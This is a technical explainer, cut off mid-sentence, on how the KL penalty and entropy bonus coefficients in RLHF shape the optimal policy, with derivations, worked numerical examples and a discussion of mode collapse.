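# How KL and entropy regularisation strength determines the optimal policy in reinforcement learning from human feedback

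## What do the KL penalty and the entropy bonus do in training from human feedback?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. It usually comes after the model has learned to predict text and to imitate example answers. RLHF raises the probability of responses that people would prefer, and most versions also penalise the model for differing from the starting model. A coefficient sets the size of that penalty. Together with the reward and the starting model, it determines which behaviour is optimal under the training objective.

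A *prompt* is the text a user supplies, and a *response* is the text the model returns. The model writes a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens. The model therefore defines, for any prompt x, a probability distribution over all possible responses y. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called the *policy*, written π(y|x). Long responses have tiny probabilities, so it is easier to work with logarithms. All logarithms here are natural, so they are measured in *nats*.

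### From comparisons to a reward

Reinforcement learning needs a number to maximise, but Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) noted in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that their labellers struggled to give consistent absolute scores. The researchers instead showed them several responses to one prompt and asked them to pick the best. A *reward model* then learns to predict those choices. It is typically a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number r(x, y).

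The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. For two responses to the same prompt,

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r(x,y_2) - r(x,y_1)}}, \qquad \log\frac{P(y_1 \text{ preferred})}{P(y_2 \text{ preferred})} = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2).$$

The log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference in their rewards. If the rewards are equal, people pick each response 50% of the time. If they differ by 1, people pick the higher-reward response about 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3, about 95%. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which fitted rewards to human comparisons in this way, likens this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its weights to maximise the probability of the choices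 labellers made.

The formula uses only differences in reward, so adding 5 to the reward of every response changes no prediction and the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, shifted their reward model's output so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged zero. The formula also means that the difference in reward between two responses measures how reliably people prefer one to the other, not how much they care. A trivial flaw that everyone notices can therefore produce a larger difference in reward than a serious flaw that labellers disagree about.

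The labels are noisy too. In the same summarisation project, researchers agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons. Fitting therefore produces a *proxy reward*, a learned stand-in for the true reward the developers care about.

### The objective

With a reward in hand, training looks for a policy that scores well on the following objective, averaged over prompts:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \;+\; \eta\,H(\pi).$$

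The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second is the KL penalty, weighted by the *KL coefficient* β. It measures how far the policy has moved from the *reference policy* π_ref, a fixed model, usually a copy of the one training starts from. The third is the entropy bonus, weighted by the *entropy coefficient* η, which favours policies that spread their probability widely. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) analyses the objective in this general form. Much of the RLHF literature sets η to zero and keeps only the KL penalty, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as the most popular form of regularisation in the field.

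The definitions of the two regularisers are

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right], \qquad H(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log \pi(y|x)\right].$$

*KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence* is the average log-ratio of one distribution's probabilities to another's. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. *Entropy* is the average negative log-probability that a policy assigns to its own responses. It is zero when one response has all the probability and largest when every response is equally likely.

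Suppose a prompt has just two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy gives A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. After some training the policy gives A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.9. Then

- KL(π, π_ref) = 0.1 × log(0.1/0.6) + 0.9 × log(0.9/0.4) ≈ −0.179 + 0.730 = 0.551 nats
- H(π) = −0.1 × log 0.1 − 0.9 × log 0.9 ≈ 0.230 + 0.095 = 0.325 nats

The order of the arguments matters. Averaging over the reference's responses instead gives KL(π_ref, π) ≈ 0.751. RLHF normally averages over the policy's responses (*reverse KL*), which a training run can estimate from responses the policy is generating anyway. It scores each sampled response under both models and subtracts β times the difference in log-probability (policy minus reference) from the reward. In the example, this lowers the reward for a sampled B by 0.81β and raises it for a sampled A by 1.79β,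 because the policy now gives A less often than the reference does. The penalty on a single response can therefore be negative, although the average over the policy's distribution cannot.

The log-ratio of a response is a sum over its tokens, so small shifts add up in long responses. A shift of 0.01 nats per token comes to 5 nats over 500 tokens.

If A has reward 0, B has reward 1, and there is no entropy bonus, the reference policy scores 0.4 on the objective and the trained policy scores 0.9 − 0.551β. At β = 0.1 the trained policy scores 0.845, well above the reference policy. At β = 1 it scores 0.349, which is below the reference policy.

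### The entropy bonus inside the KL penalty

The KL penalty and the entropy bonus look like separate devices, but the first contains the second. Splitting the logarithm of the ratio gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \underbrace{-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)]}_{\text{cross-entropy}} \;-\; H(\pi).$$

The *cross-entropy* is the average surprise of the policy's responses as the reference model would measure it: low when the policy writes things the reference finds likely, high when it writes things the reference finds strange. Subtracting β times the KL divergence therefore does two things at once. It adds an entropy bonus of weight β, and it adds β log π_ref(y|x) to the reward of each response. *REAR* (2026) folds this last quantity into a reshaped reward, and the same can be done with all three terms of the objective:

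$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\right] + (\beta + \eta)\,H(\pi).$$

So the total weight on entropy is β + η, and a run with η = 0 still has an entropy bonus. Raising η pushes the policy to spread out more without strengthening the pull towards the reference.

The terms behave very differently in the two-response example, which uses the same reference as before (0.6 for A, 0.4 for B). All values are in nats.

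| Policy (A, B) | Cross-entropy | Entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.673 | 0.673 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.714 | 0.693 | 0.020 |
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0.876 | 0.325 | 0.551 |
| 1, 0 | 0.511 | 0 | 0.511 |
| 0, 1 | 0.916 | 0 | 0.916 |

The entropy bonus is equally low for "always A" and "always B", whereas the KL penalty is almost twice as large for "always B", because B is less likely under the reference policy. The entropy bonus is also higher for an even split than for the reference policy's own proportions. This is harmless with two sensible responses, but it matters a great deal with real text, because nearly all possible strings of tokens are gibberish and a policy with maximum entropy would produce almost nothing else. The cross-entropy part of the KL penalty confines the spread of probability to plausible language.

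The cross-entropy part is not enough by itself, because it is lowest in the table for "always A", the policy that gives only the reference's most likely response. Without the entropy, the objective is an average of one score per response, which a policy can maximise by always giving the highest-scoring response.

### Where the penalty came from

*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this difference. It trained small recurrent networks to write melodies and propose drug-like molecules. The aim was to reward good musical structure, for example, without erasing what the network had learned from real tunes. The simplest variant added the original network's log-probability to the reward, and its optimal policy was deterministic. Another variant penalised the full KL divergence, an idea taken from a branch of control theory called KL control. This penalty includes an entropy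 term, which made the optimal policy stochastic.

Two years later, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) applied the method to chatbots that learned from people's reactions in conversation. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* splits the penalty into the same two parts and gives a reason for each. The log-probability under the original model biases the chatbot towards realistic text. The entropy term helps prevent the chatbot from repeating a few dull replies, a well-known problem in dialogue systems.

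Ziegler and colleagues then applied the penalty to a pretrained language model, the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, with a reward model fitted to human choices, a setup much like today's RLHF.

There are two justifications for the KL penalty. First, it keeps text fluent and varied. In some of the experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, labellers judged only whether a continuation had the right style, so the penalty had to keep it coherent and on topic. Second, it keeps the policy's outputs close to the kinds of text the reward model was trained on. The reward model's scores may mean little on very different text, and a policy trained to maximise them will exploit the errors. Stiennon and colleagues give both reasons, and describe the KL term in its first role as an entropy bonus.

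Distrust of the reward model is a reason for the penalty only as long as the reward is a proxy, but the case for variety applies even if the reward is perfect, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Maximising reward alone puts all the probability on the top-scoring response, and they say nobody would want a language model that produces only that one text, however good it is. They concede that one might want just the single best translation or summary, but reply that a full distribution is still useful there, for instance as a measure of the model's uncertainty. That seems right, but it is a weaker reason than the one for open-ended writing.

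### What a value of β means

β is a price. It states how much reward a policy must gain to justify one more nat of divergence, so its meaning depends on the units of the reward. Multiply every reward by ten, and β must also grow tenfold to leave the best policy unchanged. Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, make the point explicit by dividing the whole objective by the scale of the reward, which leaves only the ratio of penalty coefficient to reward scale. The same holds for η.

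Knowing that a team used β = 0.05 is therefore not very informative without the scale of the rewards. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the original model's responses, which gives β a definite interpretation. Stiennon and colleagues report setting only the mean, so the spread of their rewards depends on how the reward model was fitted.

Papers differ in how they write the strength of the KL penalty. Without an entropy bonus, the optimal policy is the reference policy reweighted by exp(r/β), where β is the penalty's weight, but some authors use a symbol for the multiplier of r in that exponent instead. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) multiplies the reward by β and weights the KL divergence by 1/β, so a large β there means a weak penalty. Other works write τ, c or λ for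 the penalty's weight. In this report, β always weights the penalty, so a small β means weak regularisation, and λ stands for 1/β.

### Rewards from a checker, and the algorithms

For some tasks, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program with a set of tests, a checker can score the response directly, without human judgement. This score, called a *verifiable reward*, is typically 1 if the response is correct and 0 if it is not. The objective keeps the same form, but the risk of an unreliable reward model becomes a much weaker reason to include the KL penalty. Lambert reports in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* that many recent recipes for reasoning models omit the penalty.

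Most work in the literature uses one of two algorithms to optimise the policy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Ziegler's and Stiennon's teams both used, samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and makes the better ones more likely in small steps. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of responses to one prompt and reinforces each according to how its reward compares with the rest of the group. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) sets out the GRPO objective. Both algorithms only approximately maximise the objective, so the trained policy can differ from the policy that is optimal for the chosen coefficients.

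## Which policy is optimal at a given regularisation strength?

PPO and GRPO only approximate the optimal policy, but that policy has an exact formula. For a given prompt, reward and reference policy, and with at least one coefficient above zero, a single policy maximises the objective:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)^{\frac{\beta}{\beta+\eta}}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta+\eta}\right).$$

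The optimal policy's probability for a response is proportional to the reference policy's probability raised to the power β/(β+η), multiplied by exp(reward/(β+η)). Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

### Deriving the formula

GX-Chen and colleagues prove this for the objective with both regularisers, and the proof takes only algebra. The policy can treat each prompt separately, so it is enough to consider one prompt and drop x from the notation. Writing out the entropy in the combined form of the objective given earlier leaves a single average:

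$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\,r(y) + \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) - (\beta+\eta)\log\pi(y)\,\big].$$

Now take out the factor −(β+η) and collect the reward and the reference probability into a single quantity g:

$$J(\pi) = -(\beta+\eta)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(y) - \log g(y)\big], \qquad g(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\frac{\beta}{\beta+\eta}}\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta+\eta}\right).$$

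The average now looks like a KL divergence between π and g, except that the values of g do not sum to one. Let Z be their sum and let π* = g/Z, which is a proper distribution. Then log g = log π* + log Z, and

$$J(\pi) = (\beta+\eta)\log Z \;-\; (\beta+\eta)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi^*).$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the unique optimal policy, with a score of (β+η) log Z. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel derived the KL-only version in the same way for reinforcement learning in general in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (2017), two years before Ziegler and colleagues applied a KL penalty to GPT-2.

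The optimum has this form because every response must have the same net score, defined as r + β log π_ref − (β+η) log π. If one response had a higher net score than another, moving a little probability from the other to it would raise the objective. The move would also lower its net score, because −log π falls as π rises, so the gains stop once the scores are equal. Setting the net score to a constant and solving for π gives the formula.

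The proof requires Z to be finite. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that with only a KL penalty, an upper bound on the reward is enough, because the reference probabilities sum to one. With only an entropy bonus, Z can be infinite even when the reward is bounded. If responses can be arbitrarily long, there are infinitely many of them, so a policy's entropy can be arbitrarily high, and no optimal policy exists if the reward has a lower bound. Training runs always cap the length, so this is a technicality, but it is an early sign of a practical problem with entropy.

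### KL only, entropy only, and both

Setting η to zero gives the KL-only optimum:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

When β is very large, the exponential is close to 1 for every response, and the optimal policy is almost the same as the reference policy. As β approaches zero, the response with the highest reward has nearly all the probability. If several responses tie for the highest reward, the probability is split among them in the same proportions as under the reference policy. At any β, a response with zero probability under the reference policy also has zero probability under the optimal policy, however high its reward.

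Setting β to zero instead gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\eta}\right).$$

The optimal policy no longer depends on the reference policy, so two teams that start from very different models but share a reward and an η have the same optimal policy, although their training runs may end up far apart. A small η again favours the highest reward. As η becomes very large, the optimal policy approaches the uniform distribution over all strings of tokens, whereas a large β would bring it close to the reference policy.

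As Schulman and colleagues note, a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy is equivalent to an entropy bonus, up to a constant. This is because the policy's KL divergence from a uniform distribution over N responses equals log N minus the policy's entropy.

With both terms, the optimal policy is the same as under a KL penalty alone with weight β+η and a flattened reference. The flattening, which GX-Chen and colleagues call tempering, raises the reference probabilities to the power β/(β+η). This power lies between 0 and 1, so it brings the probabilities closer together. Raising η flattens the reference further and reduces the influence of the reward. Raising β also reduces the influence of the reward, but it moves the reference back towards its original shape. If both coefficients shrink towards zero in a fixed ratio, the flattening stays the same and the reward increasingly determines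 the policy.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and their rewards are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, so the least likely response is slightly the best. At β = 0.1 with no entropy bonus, the three products are 0.70 × e⁵, 0.25 × e⁶ and 0.05 × e⁷. Dividing all three by e⁵ leaves 0.700, 0.680 and 0.369, which sum to 1.749. The optimal probabilities are therefore 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. The same calculation at other settings gives:

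| β | η | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| 0.01 | 0 | <0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

The reward barely affects the optimal policy at β = 1 but almost entirely determines it at β = 0.01, even though the rewards differ by only 0.1 from one response to the next. Most of this change happens between β = 0.1 and β = 0.01.

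Three of the rows have β + η = 0.1, so the reward has the same influence in each and only the effective reference differs. With KL alone, the effective reference is 0.70/0.25/0.05 for A, B and C. With equal coefficients, the formula takes square roots, which flattens it to 0.54/0.32/0.14 after normalisation. With entropy alone, it is uniform. As the preference for A fades, C's share of the optimal policy rises from 0.21 to 0.43 to 0.67. The entropy-only policy is the most concentrated of the three because the reference favours A while the reward favours C, and the KL penalty balances one against the other. So entropy does not always preserve the reference's preferences or spread probability more evenly than the KL penalty does.

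The example also confirms that the net scores are equal. At β = 0.1, A's net score is 0.5 − 0.1 × log(0.400/0.70) = 0.556. B and C have the same net score, which equals β log Z, the highest achievable value of the objective.

### The optimal policy as a target

The last line of the derivation also gives the score of every other policy, which is below the best possible score by (β+η) × KL(π, π*). In the example at β = 0.1, the reference policy has a divergence of 0.209 nats from the optimal policy, so it should score 0.021 less than the optimal policy's 0.556. This matches its score of 0.535, which equals its average reward because it incurs no penalty. "Always C" has the highest average reward, 0.7, but scores only 0.400 because its divergence from the optimal policy is 1.555 nats.

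Maximising the objective is therefore equivalent to minimising the KL divergence to a fixed target distribution, π*. The divergence in the shortfall measures the policy's distance from this target, whereas the KL penalty measures its distance from the reference policy. Because log Z does not depend on the policy, a gradient step that increases the KL-regularised objective also decreases the divergence to the target, as GX-Chen and colleagues show.

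Developers cannot directly compute the target and sample from it, because Z is a sum over every possible response. A real network also cannot represent every distribution, so the target may be out of reach. Dymetman's version of the result covers this case by showing that, within any restricted set of policies, the policy with the best objective has the smallest KL(π, π*). Training then favours the policy nearest the target by that measure, but that policy may still differ from the target in important ways.

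A flexible enough policy can match a target distribution with several peaks under either direction of the KL divergence. Whether the *optimal policy* has one peak or several therefore depends on the target, which the reward, the reference policy and the coefficients determine. People often call the direction used here *mode-seeking*, meaning that it leads to a policy that covers one cluster of good responses and ignores the others. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this intuition comes from fitting very simple distributions, such as a single bell curve, to complicated ones.

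For a KL-only objective, Schulman and colleagues rearrange the formula to express the reward as β log(π*/π_ref) plus a constant, so any policy that shares the reference's support is optimal for some reward. In the earlier two-response example of the KL penalty, training raised the probability of B from 0.4 to 0.9. If B's reward is higher by 1, that policy is optimal at β ≈ 0.38. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives B a probability above 99.9%, so the trained policy is still short of the optimum.

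### The reward as evidence

Korbak and colleagues read the KL-only formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, the factor exp(r/β) is the evidence about each response, and the optimal policy is the posterior. Their derivation introduces a yes-or-no event, roughly "this response is optimal", and gives it probability e^r for a response with reward r, so rewards must be zero or less. Any bounded reward can be shifted to meet this requirement, because subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. If the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, then at β = 1 the optimal policy is the reference model's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

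β sets how much the evidence counts. At β = 0.1 the factor is e^(10r), the same as for ten independent verdicts that each have probability e^r. A low β thus treats one reward score as if it were many separate confirmations, which is a strong assumption if the score comes from a noisy reward model. An entropy bonus changes the prior as well. It flattens the reference policy before the evidence comes in, and with entropy alone the prior is completely flat.

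Korbak and colleagues argue that maximising reward alone leads to collapse because of the objective itself, not poor exploration. Poor exploration can worsen the collapse, but a learner that sampled every possible text evenly would have the same collapsed optimum and would find it more reliably.

This is right about β = 0 but less informative about small positive values. Any positive β leaves some probability on every response that the reference could give, but in the worked example at β = 0.01, A and B share about 0.02%, too little for useful variety. GX-Chen and colleagues stress that a KL penalty guarantees a target distribution, but low coefficients often specify one that has already collapsed. Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian view offers limited guidance on choosing such settings.

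The Bayesian view distinguishes between specifying a bad target and failing to reach a good one. If a trained model repeats itself, the optimal policy may be repetitive, or it may be varied and training may have failed to reach it. These problems have different remedies, and a developer cannot tell from the model's output alone which one is needed.

Korbak and colleagues also ask whether reinforcement learning is the right framework for this problem, since methods that match a target distribution without reinforcement learning also work well. In his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), Korbak treats RLHF as a special case of distribution matching, which also allows other targets and divergences. The mathematics is the same under either description, but in practice someone who thinks in terms of targets will ask what distribution they want before choosing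 a coefficient.

### Why entropy alone suits text badly

The largest η that keeps gibberish out of the entropy-only optimum depends on the number of possible strings. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰, or about e¹¹⁵¹, possible responses of 100 tokens.

Suppose every gibberish string has reward 0 and a few good responses have reward 1. Under the entropy-only optimum, each good response is e^(1/η) times as likely as each gibberish string. At η = 0.1 that factor is about 22,000, which is far too small to offset the e¹¹⁵¹ gibberish strings. The good responses hold most of the probability only if η is below about 1/1151, or 0.0009. Having a million good responses instead of a few raises that threshold by only about 1%. The threshold is inversely proportional to response length, and falls to about 0.00009 at 1,000 tokens. A KL penalty has no such threshold. If gibberish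 has a lower reward than the good responses, the KL-only optimum makes it less likely relative to them than it was under the reference policy, at every β.

The same number appears in a bound on the reward lost to the entropy bonus. In *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, Shen (2025) shows that this loss is at most η × (T log V − log M), where T is the length, V is the vocabulary size and M is the number of optimal responses. With the figures above and one optimal response, this is 1151η, which reaches one full unit of reward at η ≈ 0.0009. The bound also has a term for training that has not fully converged, with η in its denominator. This term reflects the usual argument for an entropy bonus, that it keeps a policy exploring instead of settling too early. In Shen's test of the trade-off on an artificial problem with 100,000 actions, the bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal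 and stopped helping at around five.

With a verifiable reward whose checker tests only the final answer, the entropy-only optimum produces mostly gibberish even when η is tiny. A page of gibberish that ends in the correct number earns the same reward as a clear solution, so the two are equally likely at every η, and there are vastly more strings of gibberish. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) make a related argument in *The Illusion of Diversity*. Incorrect responses so outnumber correct ones that maximising entropy over all responses mostly spreads probability among different errors, so high entropy can look like useful variety when it is not.

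Adding a KL penalty helps, but its strength relative to the entropy bonus matters. Suppose that at each position a reference policy gives one sensible token 99.9% and divides the other 0.1% evenly among 100,000 junk tokens. With β = η, the formula takes the square root of each probability, which looked harmless with three responses but can do serious damage with 100,000 tokens. The sensible token keeps a weight of about 1, while each junk token goes from 0.00000001 to 0.0001, giving the junk tokens a combined weight of 10. Before the reward is applied, 91% of the probability at each position is therefore on junk. Over 100 tokens, a one-unit reward advantage for text without junk overcomes this only if β + η is below about 0.004. If η is one ninth of β, the junk share is only 0.6% per position, and the same advantage easily outweighs it at β + η = 0.1.

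### Whole responses and single tokens

The entropy in the formula is that of whole responses. Training software usually adds a bonus for the entropy of the next-token distribution at each position. The chain rule of probability connects the two, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE-RL*, prove:

$$H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t} H_t\right],$$

where H_t is the entropy of the next-token distribution at position t, given the tokens so far. A bonus on the expected sum of the token entropies is therefore a bonus on whole-response entropy. The usual implementation differs from this in two respects.

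One difference between the software's coefficient and η is that the software averages the regularisation term over tokens instead of summing it. If every response has 500 tokens, a coefficient of 0.01 on the average corresponds to an η of 0.00002, so using 0.01 directly in the formula for π* would overstate η by a factor of 500. When response lengths vary, no single conversion works, and Wang and colleagues caution that the average no longer tracks the entropy of the whole response.

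The other difference is in the gradient. Changing a policy alters its entropy directly, by changing the next-token distributions at the positions the model reaches. It also alters entropy indirectly, by changing which positions the model reaches, because some positions have higher entropy than others. The usual bonus counts only the direct effect. Schulman and colleagues call this the "naive" entropy bonus, as opposed to a "proper" one that treats future entropy as part of the reward. *Policy Optimization Reinforcement Learning with Entropy Regularization* (2019) draws the same distinction, noting that the two methods have the same loss function but only the proper one includes entropy when estimating future value.

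A small example shows that this changes the optimum. Suppose the first token is either X, which completes the response, or Y, which leads to eight possible endings, and all nine responses have the same reward. The policy with the highest whole-response entropy gives each response probability 1/9, so it chooses Y with probability 8/9. The naive bonus makes each step uniform on its own, so Y has probability 1/2 and each response that starts with Y has probability 1/16. The whole-response entropy is 2.20 nats for the first policy and 1.73 for the second. The formula for π* describes only the first policy. Subtracting a KL penalty from the reward avoids this problem, because the return for each early token then includes the penalties on later tokens.

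Neither version of the bonus distinguishes good variety from bad. Fu and colleagues call token entropy "locally blind" because a model can keep it high by choosing randomly among plausible tokens that lead to wrong answers. *TRE* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the harm grows with response length. If the bonus moves probability ε to invalid tokens at each step, a response of T tokens avoids them all with probability (1−ε)^T. At ε = 0.001, this probability is 90% for 100 tokens and under 2% for 4,096.

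Their experiments with PPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model fit this account. On competition mathematics, coefficients of 0.001 and 0.0001 improved accuracy when responses were limited to 512 tokens, but every coefficient they tried reduced it at limits of 4,096 and above. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, a coefficient of 0.01 lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points at a limit of 32 tokens and by 64.1 points at 512, which was nearly all the accuracy plain PPO had reached. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes such a failure in a model trained with a naive entropy bonus, where the next-token distribution became nearly uniform and many meaningless tokens rose to the top.

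Wang and colleagues found a milder effect with GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 51.6% without an entropy bonus, 51.7% with a coefficient of 0.01, 51.1% with 0.03 and 47.2% with 0.05. Each figure comes from a single training seed, so only the drop at 0.05 looks meaningful.

The optimal policy does not explain that drop, because 0.05 is below the gibberish threshold. For a length-averaged bonus, the threshold calculated above becomes 1/log(100,000), or about 0.087, at any length. GRPO also divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group, which is at most 0.5 for rewards of 0 and 1, so the true threshold should be higher still. The training process is a more likely cause, because the entropy gradient acts on the whole vocabulary at every position, while the reward signal in these runs came from only eight sampled responses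 per prompt.

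## How do small reward differences become large probability ratios?

Comparing two responses to the same prompt does not require the constant Z(x). Dividing the KL-only formula for one response by the formula for another cancels Z, and taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

The log-ratio of two responses' probabilities under the optimal policy equals their log-ratio under the reference policy plus their reward difference divided by β. GX-Chen and colleagues base their analysis of collapse on this identity, which, for a given β, requires only the rewards and the reference probabilities. Exponentiating both sides shows that the optimal policy multiplies the reference probability ratio by the exponential of the reward difference over β, so halving β squares this factor.

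If the reference policy makes the two responses equally likely, only the reward term remains. For a reward difference of 0.1:

| β | Reward difference / β | Ratio under the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 10 | about 22,000 to 1 |
| 0.001 | 100 | about 10⁴³ to 1 |

GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value. At that setting, the optimal policy would in practice never produce the second response.

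An entropy-only objective has the same problem, with η in place of β. The reference term also disappears, so the table then covers any two responses, however likely they were before training. With both regularisers the formula becomes

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{1}{\beta+\eta}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + r(y_1) - r(y_2)\right].$$

Raising β shrinks the probability ratios between good responses, but also those between good and bad ones. At β = 0.1, if two responses start out equally likely, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better one about 2.7 times as likely as the other, and a difference of 0.5 makes it about 150 times as likely. If there are thousands of responses that are worse by 0.5, they will together be more likely than the better one. GX-Chen and colleagues saw both effects when they trained a toy policy over 100 tokens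 for 3,000 gradient steps. With a low β, the policy put its probability on the single highest-reward token. With a high β, it covered the good tokens better, though still imperfectly, and gave more probability to the bad ones.

### When a rarer response overtakes a commoner one

Two responses seldom have equal reference probabilities. Suppose y₂ has the higher reward but y₁ is more likely under the reference policy. Setting their ratio under the optimal policy to one and solving for β gives the crossover:

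$$\beta_{\text{cross}} = \frac{r(y_2) - r(y_1)}{\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}.$$

Above this value the optimal policy favours the commoner response, and below it the better one.

In an example from GX-Chen and colleagues, the commoner response has reward 0.75 and log-probability −4.05, and the rarer one has reward 1.0 and log-probability −5.95. The reference policy therefore favours the first by e^1.9, or 6.7 to 1. The crossover is 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. In their simulation, the trained policy's preference did flip between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. (The same formula puts the point where C overtakes A in the earlier three-response example at 0.076.)

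By the ratio formula, the probabilities of the two responses are within a factor of two of each other only in a narrow range of β, from about 0.10 to 0.21. At β = 0.15, the more common response is 1.3 times as likely as the rarer one. At β = 0.10, the rarer response is 1.8 times as likely as the more common one, and at β = 0.01 it is ten billion times as likely.

GX-Chen and colleagues describe β as a knob that selects between rarer responses with higher rewards and more common responses with lower ones. The β at which the rarer response becomes the more likely one differs from pair to pair, but the same β applies to every pair. For long responses, this crossover can be very low. If a response is 50 nats less likely than its rival under the reference policy and its reward is one unit higher, it overtakes the rival only when β falls below 0.02. At that β, a reward difference of 0.1 between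 two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy produces a probability ratio of about 150 to 1. A β low enough to favour a good but improbable response therefore also magnifies trivial reward differences among the probable ones.

Strengthening the entropy bonus by raising η brings the probability ratio of the two responses closer to 1 but does not move the crossover. In the formula with both regularisers, the sign of the bracket determines which response is more probable, and η appears only outside the bracket.

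### Many slightly worse responses

A ratio of 22,000 to 1 between two responses sounds like collapse, but it need not be if a great many responses share the slightly lower reward. Take one best response and N others that each trail it by Δ, all equally likely under the reference policy. Each of the others has e^(−Δ/β) times the probability of the best one, so together they outweigh it when N e^(−Δ/β) is greater than 1, which means

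$$\beta > \frac{\Delta}{\ln N}.$$

For Δ = 0.1, the threshold value of β is 0.043 with ten alternatives, 0.014 with a thousand and 0.0072 with a million. At β = 0.01, a thousand alternatives together have about 4% of the probability, while a million have about 98%. Halving β to 0.005 reduces the million alternatives' share to 0.2%.

If the reference probabilities differ, N becomes the reference probability of the whole group divided by that of the best response. N can then be enormous for text, because any particular long response is extremely unlikely. Suppose the best response has a reference probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰ and the responses that trail it by 0.1 together have a reference probability of one half. The threshold is then about 0.001, so the optimal policy at β = 0.01 is still varied, even though the pairwise table gives a ratio of 22,000 to 1 for two equally likely responses with the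 same reward gap. The pairwise ratio measures how strongly the objective discriminates between two responses, but how varied the policy remains depends on how many responses are nearly tied with the best one.

### From preferences to probabilities

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward difference is the log-odds of a preference. If a fraction p of people prefer y₁ to y₂, the ratio formula therefore becomes

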